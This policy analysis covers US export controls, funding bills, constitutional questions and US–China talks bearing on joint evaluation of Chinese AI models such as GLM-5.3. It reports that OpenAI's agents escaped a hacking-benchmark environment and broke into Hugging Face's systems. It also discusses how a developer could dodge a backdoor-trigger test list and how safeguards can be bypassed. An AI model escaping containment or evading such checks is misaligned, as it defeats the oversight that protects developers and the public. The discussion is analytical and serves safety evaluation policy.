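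Two university associations objected to what they called the bill's "enormously broad definitions", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). They argued that universities would have to end work with many foreign institutions to keep their federal funding. The Association of American Universities (AAU) also predicted that the disclosure rules, which covered gifts of any value, conference attendance and personal travel, would have a chilling effect. The objection to the definitions is persuasive, because a professor can check 12 lists but can't easily find out whether another department at a Chinese university supports cyber operations.

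BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) said the bill would bar collaborations such as a cancer study by the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities that used data from 8,575 tumours. The bill may not cover that study, because the funding ban applied to researchers at universities and the institute is a government body.

The House passed the amendment as part of its defence bill on 10 September 2025. STM's *SAFE Research Act sparks debate over international collaboration* reported that the Senate's version did not include it. Congress left the amendment out of the final act.

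In May 2026 Moolenaar tried again with a narrower bill, joined by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The US House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) would prohibit researchers from using federal awards to work with organizations on government blacklists or people associated with them. It names 14 lists, including the Entity List, and covers similar lists that the president or certain cabinet members designate. Joint papers, shared software and visiting scholars count as collaboration when part of a federally funded project. The bill sets no fines and leaves enforcement to guidance from the White House science office. It went to the House Science Committee.

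Under this bill, a university could still use private money to test GLM-5.3 with BAAI. It could also use a federal grant to test the model with Tsinghua if Tsinghua is not on any of the lists, although the funding agency might have stricter rules.

An agency could waive the ban if a collaboration was essential for a scientific, public health or national security purpose that researchers could not reasonably achieve without it. A university might struggle to meet this condition for a joint evaluation, because Americans can test an open-weight model on their own. It would need to show what the Chinese partner added, such as unpublished knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

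The bill announced in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research from China* (2026) would write the Pentagon's recent restrictions into law and extend them to other agencies. Moolenaar argues that taxpayer-funded research should never benefit American adversaries. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, he also praised NASA for suspending awards that appeared to break its rules. When NSF announced its own planned ban in July, the committee urged Congress in its *Moolenaar* press release to pass the bill so that every agency would follow the same standard.

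This bill avoids the main objection to the SAFE Research Act because a university can check whether a partner is on a list. It would still discourage some lawful work, since administrators would have to decide whether a privately funded project was separate from a federal one.

### The free-speech objection

Opponents could challenge a ban on sharing models, or on studying them with Chinese partners, under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Their argument has four premises:

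1. Computer code is speech.
2. Model weights deserve the same protection as code.
3. The ban restricts that speech.
4. The government can't justify such a broad restriction.

Courts have largely accepted the first premise. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court had ruled against similar controls in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but it withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case.

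Protection for code has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. The government could make the same argument about a model that helps people break into computers.

The second premise is much less certain. Unlike source code, which people write and read, weights come from a training process, and nobody can read them in the ordinary sense. Supporters of protection can reply that *Corley* also covered object code, which few people can read, and that researchers study weights to learn how models work. No American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

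The nonprofit can challenge Hawley's research ban without showing that model weights are speech, because its paper with Tsinghua describes a test in words and numbers, which are plainly speech. The third premise is therefore easier to establish for a ban on joint research than for a ban on importing weights. If weights are speech, opponents of the import ban could cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist publications from abroad.

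The government's best reply to the fourth premise is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The ban applied to speech that Americans coordinated with the groups, not to independent advocacy. Similarly, Hawley's bill would ban a joint paper with Tsinghua but not a paper that the nonprofit wrote alone. But a court could find the bill far too broad, because it covers every university in China, while the earlier law covered groups that the government had individually designated as terrorist organisations.

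In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face an American ban. The justices accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. That concern would apply to DeepSeek's app but much less to a joint test on an isolated machine.

Funding limits are easier to defend, because the government can generally choose which research to pay for. But it has less freedom to control what recipients do with other money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal AIDS money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule affected their speech outside the funded programme. The SAFE Research Act would be more vulnerable to this objection than Moolenaar's later bill, because it could deny a grant over an earlier, privately funded paper.

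### The exemption for informational materials

Companies could challenge a Commerce Department ban on Chinese models without relying on the First Amendment. The department's power over foreign technology comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions. Congress amended the act in 1988 and 1994 so that presidents could not use it to block the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and its examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs.

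If weights are informational materials, the department can't use its emergency powers to stop Americans from importing them. A company could argue that a weights file is entirely information and that the examples in the law are not a complete list. The government could reply that people run a model to do work, which makes weights more like a machine than a publication or film. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules also exclude some software exports from the exemption for informational materials.

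In 2020 two federal judges applied the exemption to TikTok, blocking restrictions on the app partly because the restrictions would probably have interfered with the videos and other material that users shared. Both decisions were preliminary and concerned what people shared through the app rather than the software itself. They would therefore help a company seeking to use Chinese weights only if a court first accepted that weights are informational materials. No court appears to have ruled on that question either.

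The government could try to avoid the problem by restricting only how companies use models inside the United States, for example in power stations or banks. Opponents would argue that banning the use of imported information indirectly bans importing it. This argument would be stronger against a ban on all use than against a safety rule for power stations that covered American and Chinese models alike.

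The exemption would not protect the nonprofit from Hawley's bill, because the bill would use emergency powers only for its investment ban. Its bans on imports, exports and joint research would be ordinary law, and the nonprofit would have to challenge them under the Constitution.

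## US–China government talks and the dispute over sharing test methods

While Congress considered new limits on Chinese AI, the Trump administration opened talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected it to cover ways of testing models before release. The talks have not changed any export rule or funding condition, but they give American officials an occasion to share test methods with China. There are serious arguments for and against doing so.

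### From the Beijing summit to the SI Dialogue

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government explicitly mentioned their competition over technology in its account of the meeting.

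The United States was also penalising Chinese companies at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, and on refineries that had bought Iranian oil.

Talks on AI became more specific on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's commerce ministry called this round the two countries' first dialogue on AI and described it as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators therefore began the dialogue, but a discussion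 of test methods would need people who test models.

Trump hosted Xi at the White House four days later. In a fact sheet released after the visit, the White House announced the SI Dialogue, named after "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The two governments would use it to discuss AI's dangers and benefits, and were due to hold the next exchange by November. The White House also announced a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what a report would contain.

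The administration set limits on the dialogue from the start. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

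### The November meeting

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

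The presidents met on 19 November and discussed AI. According to the Chinese account, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China republished from the state news agency, Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account does not mention a session of the SI Dialogue or any testing.

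The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed to draw up common safety rules for AI, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, whose report gives no details of the rules.

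It is therefore unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange, or officials may have met separately without announcing it. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published an agenda, a list of participants or an agreed test method, and there is no public sign that they discussed joint testing.

Even the exchange Bessent described would not be a joint evaluation, because each delegation could explain how its own country tests models without the two running a test together. The presidents have another chance to go further in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

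### What the talks change in law

The September agreement is a political commitment. It does not amend the EAR, remove BAAI or Z.ai from the Entity List, or let a university spend a Pentagon grant on work with either of them.

Those limits change only when the responsible body acts. BIS can publish a new rule or grant a licence, and the End-User Review Committee can vote to remove a listed organisation. A funding agency can relax its own conditions, but only Congress can repeal those written into law.

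After Trump and Xi met for trade talks in Busan in 2025, for example, BIS formally suspended its rule on companies owned by listed entities. Exporters could not have relied on the presidents' understanding alone, because the rule stayed in force until BIS changed the regulations.

The SI Dialogue has not led to a similar change for AI testing. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

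The bans on using Chinese AI in government still apply, so CAISI would probably need an exception to run an unreleased DeepSeek model that Chinese officials offered through the dialogue.

### What officials can share

American officials are free to discuss published material. CAISI's draft guide to benchmark evaluations is online, so they could go through it in detail with a Chinese delegation. General discussion of risks and policies is also unlikely to include anything that counts as technology under the EAR.

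Unpublished material is harder to share because federal agencies are not automatically exempt from the EAR. The licence exception for governments (GOV) in section 740.11 covers, among other things, items that a US agency exports solely for its own official use or to carry out a programme with foreign governments. The programme must be authorised by law and subject to the president's control by other means.

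CAISI could argue that a joint test agreed under the SI Dialogue is a programme of this kind. The fact sheet alone may not be enough, since it announces an exchange of views, not a testing programme. A written agreement naming the test, the items each side would provide and the legal authority for it would be much better evidence.

GOV is least likely to help with BAAI or Z.ai, because both are on the Entity List. CAISI could choose an unlisted partner or apply for a licence. BIS would normally refuse, but the departments that review the application might be more willing to approve a project the president had endorsed.

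A BIS licence would not cover weapons data, some nuclear technology or classified information. If CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model drew on secret intelligence, the officials responsible for that intelligence would have to approve its release.

### What private evaluators gain

The talks give private evaluators no new legal rights. A nonprofit that wants to send BAAI its private test code still needs a licence, even if the project serves the talks' aims. GOV also covers some exports made on an agency's behalf, so a contractor working for CAISI might qualify, but it should first get written confirmation from the agency.

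If the US and Chinese governments agreed on a test protocol and published it, anyone could use it and discuss it with a Chinese laboratory. Because both governments had accepted it, it would also be easier to defend than a protocol that a nonprofit and a Chinese institute had written privately.

The incident channel could help with urgent findings. If an American evaluator discovered that a widely used Chinese model could break out of the software meant to contain it, sending the unpublished details to the developer might require a licence. The evaluator could instead tell CAISI inside the United States, which is not an export, and the government could then decide whether to warn Beijing. This would work only if officials accepted reports from private evaluators, which neither government appears to have promised.

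An evaluator can also quote Bessent when a donor or university president asks why anyone should discuss testing with China. The quote may reassure them, but a congressional committee could still request the evaluator's emails.

### The comparison with nuclear locks

Governments have faced a similar question about nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Soviet locks were also in America's interest, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech. RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI safety measures with nuclear locks in a 2025 commentary.

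The comparison supports sharing test methods if an AI test works like a lock on a weapon. Such a lock makes the weapon harder to misuse but no more destructive, so a country can make itself safer by helping a rival install one.

However, a lock is a separate part of a weapon, while some AI safety methods change how well the whole model works. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it then helped companies turn language models into popular chatbots.

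Evaluation falls somewhere between the two. A test doesn't change the model, but a developer can use the results to change it later.

David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had decided against giving Pakistan its locks for nuclear weapons because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials also suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Chinese and American laboratories could have the same worry about each other's test software. Open source code and isolated machines would reduce the risk for both.

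### Tests as training material

Opponents of sharing can argue that a good test of a dangerous ability is also a good way to teach it to a model. For example, if a test uses simulated networks and automatically scores each attempted break-in, a developer can run its model on those networks thousands of times and reinforce the highest-scoring attempts. Elicitation methods help even more directly, because their purpose is to make the model perform better.

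This is a strong argument for keeping the best hacking tasks and elicitation methods private, but a much weaker one for withholding the rules of a test. Rules such as giving each model ten attempts at a task and reporting the uncertainty in the score do not help a Chinese laboratory train a model to hack.

Better measurement helps developers a little by showing which training changes work. But Chinese developers already know how to run benchmarks. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench without an American partner, so a conversation about error ranges would probably add little to its abilities. Evaluators could gain more from that conversation if it made American and Chinese scores comparable.

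### What a test reveals about the evaluator

A private test also reveals what its owner can detect. If CAISI tested for hidden behaviour with 500 trigger phrases and gave them to a Chinese institute, a dishonest developer who obtained the list could choose a trigger that wasn't on it. Chinese officials might also learn which dangers worry the American government most and which it doesn't yet know how to measure.

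The partners can reduce this risk by describing a method without sharing the actual prompts. For example, an American evaluator could explain that it gives a model the same programming task with and without a politically sensitive word. The House committees' November report already discussed this weakness publicly, so the explanation would give a Chinese developer little new information.

Secrecy would also make it harder to verify an agreement between the two governments. If they ever agreed to limit a dangerous use of AI, they would need tests that both trusted to check whether the other was complying, and neither is likely to trust a test it can't examine. The United States may therefore need to disclose some of its test methods deliberately, although it need not share every item it uses to find hidden flaws.

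An exchange would also show American evaluators how their Chinese counterparts work. They might learn, for example, that a Chinese institute tests carefully whether models can help someone make biological weapons but hardly tests whether they can resist human control. The United States would benefit only if the Chinese side was willing to disclose such details, so an American negotiator would have good reason to ask for comparable detail before providing any.

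### Partners with military ties

A Chinese institute may work for the military without its American partner knowing. The House committees' allegations that a military cyber bureau visited Zhipu give this concern some basis. Even an institute with no military contracts could pass on what it learned, voluntarily or because the government demanded it.

An American evaluator can't rely on the Entity List to rule out the risk that shared material will reach the Chinese military, because the US government has been slow to update the list. A safer approach is to assume that anything shared with a Chinese partner will reach the military, and to share only what would do little harm there. Under this approach, an evaluator could share a format for reporting test results but not a private collection of working hacking tools.

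Supporters of cooperation can point out that the Chinese military already has access to public benchmarks and open-weight models, so refusing to discuss public material denies it very little. But expert advice can help a military user get more out of that material. The argument also provides no defence if the American side knows it is helping Chinese military intelligence.

### Competition with China

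Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. Some opponents of cooperation may fear that talks about testing will lead to limits on American companies. Kratsios's warning about global governance reflects a similar concern.

But countries can compare test methods without agreeing to slow down. Bessent has defended both competition and cooperation. After Shenzhen, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with that competition.

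The objection would be stronger if China demanded access to American chips in exchange for sharing its test methods. The United States would then have to decide whether the information was worth the concession. Neither government's public account of the Shenzhen meeting describes such a demand.

### Common dangers and earlier access

The case for sharing test methods starts with dangers that cross borders. A criminal can use an American or Chinese model to attack hospitals in either country, and a model that escapes its developer's control could spread through computers in both. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts believe the two countries share these risks despite their competition. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation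 on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

Shared test methods would make the incident channel more useful. If Beijing warned Washington that a new model could attack a power grid without human help, American officials would need to know how often the attack had succeeded in tests, whether anyone was defending the simulated grid, and what tools the model had. They could judge the warning much faster if the two sides had already agreed on how to report such results.

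Cooperation could also teach the United States more about Chinese models. Americans already learn a lot by downloading the weights once they are public, but Bessent was talking about tests before release. An American evaluator with access to GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before Z.ai released the weights could have warned software maintainers before anyone could download the model.

Chinese developers know things that a test of the finished model may not reveal, such as what data they used and whether dangerous behaviour appeared during training, and they may not want to share this information. A developer could also give evaluators a safer version of the model than the one it later releases. Evaluators could check for this by rerunning some of the tests on the public weights.

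### Which methods are safest to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr et al., 2025) examines how far cooperation in each area of safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to cause harm. Bucknall and colleagues find that shared protocols and ways to verify what someone is doing with AI may be suitable for cooperation. Evaluation, which they consider as a separate area, is not one of the two they recommend.

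The distinction matters for the SI Dialogue because "testing" includes both protocols and the tests themselves. The table applies the paper's three criteria to material that American and Chinese evaluators might share. The ratings are rough judgements and do not come from the paper.

| Material | Could advance dangerous capabilities | Could expose sensitive information | Could give a rival a way to cause harm |
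|---|---|---|---|
| Format for reporting results | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Scores on a public benchmark | Little | Little | Little |
| Definition of a dangerous result | Little | Some, because it shows what a government fears | Little |
| Private hacking tasks | A lot, if a developer trains on them | A lot, because they show what the tests miss | A lot, if they contain working attacks |
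| Unpublished elicitation methods | A lot | Some | Some, if they help attackers use a model |
| Test software from the other side | Depends on the software | Some | Some, if it contains hidden malicious code |

Sharing only the safest material can still be valuable. If two institutes agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring method, they can run a public benchmark separately, compare their results and look for the cause of any large difference without exchanging private tasks.

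Public benchmarks may not be enough to test the most dangerous abilities. The partners could each write private tasks to an agreed specification, exchange only the scores, and then retire and publish a few tasks after each round. Each side could then check the other's standards, but both would have to replace the tasks they published.

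## One joint evaluation checked against each rule

Suppose an American nonprofit that takes no federal money wants to work with a Chinese institute to test how well GLM-5.3 can attack software and how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports hacking scores but no biology results. CAISI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models.

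Both sides will test hacking with ExploitBench and biology with 300 questions that the nonprofit has already posted online. Each side will run its own copy of the model, and they will publish the results in a joint paper that nobody else can block. The nonprofit has looked into the institute and found no work for Chinese military intelligence.

In the table, Tsinghua University is the unlisted partner and BAAI is the listed one. The table includes private material that the plan doesn't need but the partners might want to add. "Free" means the nonprofit needs no export licence, and "depends" means whether it needs one depends on the item's classification or another fact. The table is an analysis of the rules, not legal advice.

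| What passes | Tsinghua | BAAI | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's public weights | Free | Free | Published material |
| ExploitBench and the posted biology questions | Free | Free | Published material |
| Public test software, such as Inspect | Free | Free | Published material |
| Drafts of the joint paper | Free | Free | Fundamental research |
| Full logs of the public tests | Depends on whether the partners will publish them | Same | Fundamental research |
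| Private test code | Depends; free if EAR99 | Licence | Commerce Control List; Entity List |
| A private, fine-tuned copy of GLM-5.3 | Depends; free if EAR99 | Licence | Commerce Control List; Entity List |
| An unpublished elicitation method | Depends on its classification | Depends on whether it counts as technology | Commerce Control List; Entity List |
| Private test code from the Chinese side | Free to receive | Free to receive | The EAR don't restrict imports |
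| Use of the nonprofit's servers | Depends on what the partner can see there | Same | Release of technology or source code |
| Advanced chips sent to Beijing | Licence | Licence | Chip controls |
| A visit to the nonprofit's office | Depends on what staff show the visitor | Same | Deemed exports |
| Travel costs and fees | Depends on a sanctions check | Same | Treasury sanctions |

The planned test needs no licence with either partner, as long as the partners publish any logs they exchange. The two columns differ mainly on private code and models.

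Computing could still be a problem if Tsinghua can't run the full model. The partners could switch to GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters instead of 753 billion, but its scores wouldn't apply to the larger model. Tsinghua could also run the full model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Z.ai supports, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could involve export violations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The American engineers should therefore run their tests on their own machines and not log in to Tsinghua's.

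### CAISI as the American partner

If CAISI takes the nonprofit's place, the export rules still apply, although the licence exception for governments might cover some private material. CAISI can run GLM-5.3 but might not be free to run the models it would want for comparison. Z.ai's model card lists a score of 83.3 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 84.5 for GLM-5.3. A nonprofit could rerun both models to check such a small gap, but CAISI would probably need an exception from the Homeland Security order to run DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

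Unlike most nonprofits, CAISI has had access to American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which it and UK AISI tested for the Kimi K3 assessment. The strongest of these models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Those results would be a useful comparison for GLM-5.3. CAISI could show a Chinese partner the published scores, but it would have good reason to withhold the logs, which would contain working attacks by some of the most capable American models.

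A Tsinghua engineer who wanted to work at CAISI would also have to get through NIST's review of foreign researchers.

### Secret test items

Suppose the nonprofit replaces ExploitBench with 40 private hacking tasks and adds an unpublished answer key to the biology questions. It can send Tsinghua the ordinary EAR99 code. Notes on how to develop the exploits may need a licence, because the cybersecurity exception probably doesn't cover a Chinese public university. The answer key may also need a licence if it explains how to produce a controlled pathogen.

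The partners can do part of the biology test without an answer key by putting the 300 public questions to GLM-5.3 and counting how many it refuses to answer. Each should share its counts but keep the model's replies to itself, since a reply could contain dangerous details.

This measures only the model's safeguards, which people who run their own copy can get around. To find out what a determined attacker could learn from the model, evaluators have to grade its answers, so each side would need to write its own answer key and keep it private.

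### Paying the Chinese partner

Suppose the nonprofit pays Tsinghua $40,000 for computing time and human graders. This doesn't change the rest of the table, because a payment is not an export. The same is true of paying BAAI, but the nonprofit would need a licence to give BAAI a copy of its private test program.

The terms of the contract matter more than the amount of funding. If the contract lets the nonprofit suppress a result it dislikes, the work may no longer count as fundamental research. The bulk-data rule isn't a problem, because ExploitBench and the biology questions contain no personal data.

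The political risk also rises, because a congressional committee could criticise an American charity much more easily for paying a blacklisted institute than for comparing scores with one.

### An unknown software flaw

ExploitBench uses flaws that developers have already fixed. If the partners used GLM-5.3 to search current software, they would probably find new flaws, as Z.ai says it has.

The nonprofit can tell Tsinghua about a new flaw, but may need a licence to share its notes on how to exploit the flaw. It may need a licence to share even repair instructions with BAAI.

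Chinese law also limits what the partner can send back. A regulation in force since September 2021 forbids people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. A Tsinghua engineer who found such a flaw in Chrome could tell Google but not the nonprofit. The regulation also requires companies to report flaws in their own products to China's industry ministry within two days.

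The partners should therefore agree before the test that each team will report the flaws it finds to the maintainers and tell the other team only after a fix is public. They also shouldn't share live logs, because both teams would see a new flaw as soon as the model found it.

### An American open-weight model

The partners could instead test gpt-oss-120b, an American model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. The export rules treat its published weights the same way as GLM-5.3's. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including Chinese institutions, use, change and share the model.

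Some licences are stricter. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and its use policy forbids creating malicious code. An evaluator who wanted Llama 4 to write exploits would be wise to ask Meta first. GLM-5.3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai first, according to noze. That doesn't affect a nonprofit running its own copy, but it could affect a large cloud company that offered to host the model for the test.

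Breaking a licence is a dispute with the developer. It doesn't violate the export rules unless the conduct also breaks one of them.

American companies' bans on Chinese users mostly cover models that the companies host. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in unsupported countries such as China. OpenAI doesn't offer its API, which lets software use its models, in China. Tsinghua therefore can't open an account with either company to grade answers, and the nonprofit could break its own contract by lending Tsinghua its account. The nonprofit could instead run the grader itself and share the scores.

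Chinese developers still use American products in their tests. Z.ai used Anthropic's Claude Code, and it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna to judge GLM-5.3's answers on one benchmark. Z.ai doesn't explain in the model card how it got access to either product.

### Designs that avoid licences

The partners can avoid most of the licence questions by publishing a protocol and then testing separately. The protocol has to be detailed enough to specify how time is measured. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 completed 36. But noze explains that Z.ai adjusts the two hours for each model's speed, using 115 tokens (pieces of words) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. An American team that measured two hours with a stopwatch could get very different scores.

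The protocol also needs to specify how to isolate the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an ExploitGym environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If a similar break-in happened during a joint test, the partners could face questions in both countries about who was responsible, and they could not use an export licence as a defence.

The partners could reveal even less by exchanging only their results, but chance would make these hard to compare. In the UK AISI and CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, another team making ten attempts has about a 35% chance of seeing no successes. One team could report that the model can carry out the attack and the other that it can't, although both tested it properly. The partners should at least exchange the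 number of attempts and the margin of error, and repeat any test with a surprising result.

Publishing material before discussing it lets the partners learn more from each other. For example, Z.ai reported in its model card that it removed faulty anti-cheating checks from two benchmarks and had a language model look for cheating instead. An American team could try the same change, publish its code and results, and then discuss them with Z.ai, even though the company is on the Entity List. The engineers would have to stick to what they had published, because explaining an unpublished elicitation method in answer to a follow-up question might require a licence.

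For GLM-5.3, the best choice is probably for the partners to run a public benchmark separately under a published protocol, then discuss the published results. This approach wouldn't work for exploit-development notes or a pathogen answer key, which are too dangerous to publish.

### Third countries and standards bodies

Working through a third country doesn't remove the American limits. Suppose the nonprofit sends private test code to an institute in Singapore, which plans to run the test with BAAI. The code is still subject to the EAR in Singapore, so the institute needs an American licence to pass it on to BAAI. If the nonprofit knows about the plan, it needs a licence before it sends the code to Singapore.

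The institute could write its own test code, which would usually be outside the EAR unless it contained or relied on certain American technology. But American staff working on the test in Singapore would still be US persons, so they would need a licence to support Chinese military intelligence.

Miller & Chevalier describe several companies that got such rules wrong:

- Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing of its chipmaking equipment to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. BIS still treated the equipment as American, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million.
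- Bosch supplied Huawei with sensors and software made in Germany. Because the factories used equipment derived from American technology, Bosch needed American licences, and it received a penalty of about $36 million.
- Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design products to a Chinese customer whose name was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

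The goods in these cases were worth far more than a test program, but the same rules on re-exports and listed recipients would apply to the nonprofit. It would need to find out who in China would receive its code, whatever name the recipient used.

Sending computers to Singapore has also become harder. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips there since 19 November 2026, except to some users with American headquarters.

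A third country can still help by hosting meetings and publishing a protocol that both sides trust. A standards body can do the same, which may let the partners use the exclusion for standards work. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, suggests appointing people to connect informal US–China research dialogues with NIST and TC260, a Chinese standards committee.

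### What the two sides have shared so far

The best-known American–Chinese projects on AI risk have produced documents rather than test results. China Focus describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua that began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds. Private foundations fund it. The two institutions published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, with American and Chinese definitions side by side, and updated it in January 2026. Such a glossary could help evaluators agree on what counts as a dangerous capability.

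The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing in March 2024 and produced a joint statement on five "red lines", including one against AI that copies itself without human control. The Carnegie Endowment has written papers with Concordia AI. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers.

The participants in these projects exchanged ideas and drafts but didn't need to exchange private test code, so such work raises few export questions.

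Z.ai's model card comes closer to joint testing, because it includes scores from two outside evaluators next to Z.ai's own. Proximal ran a software engineering benchmark, and the card lists its main settings. Artificial Analysis ran a benchmark based on professional work. This is outside testing of a developer's model, and the card gives no sign that the evaluators shared private tests with Z.ai.

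No US government evaluator appears to have tested a model with a Chinese institution, and neither the United States nor China took part in the Singapore-led exercise on AI agents.

### Getting an answer from BIS

The nonprofit can ask BIS for three kinds of decision. In response to a classification request, BIS decides whether an item is EAR99 or has an entry on the Commerce Control List. According to BIS, each request can cover up to six items, and the nonprofit has to suggest a classification and explain it. It could submit its test program, exploit-development notes and biology answer key together. BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* (1996) gives the agency 14 days to reply.

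An advisory opinion explains how BIS interprets its rules, and BIS has 30 days to issue one. This is the better choice if the nonprofit wants to know whether its work with BAAI counts as fundamental research. The nonprofit can also ask whether a particular transfer needs a licence, but must then describe the recipient and the intended use. The opinion doesn't guarantee that BIS will later grant a licence, and it doesn't settle whether another agency's rules apply.

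If the nonprofit needs a licence, BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives the government 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president. BIS has nine days for its first review and returns the application if no licence is needed. Other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats an agency that doesn't reply in time as having no objection. Disagreements go to a series of committees. Some delays, such as certain checks on the recipient, don't count towards the 90 days.

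Many applicants wait much longer than the 62-day average for 2025. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found that 56% of the companies it surveyed in early 2026 had average waits of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies with China as a main market and 135 for the others. Respondents also complained of especially long delays for deemed exports, which would matter if the nonprofit wanted to show controlled notes to Li, its Chinese engineer.

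The survey had only 31 respondents, mostly large chip companies, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. An application for a small test program might move faster. But a separate survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), found that only 30% of respondents believed BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines.

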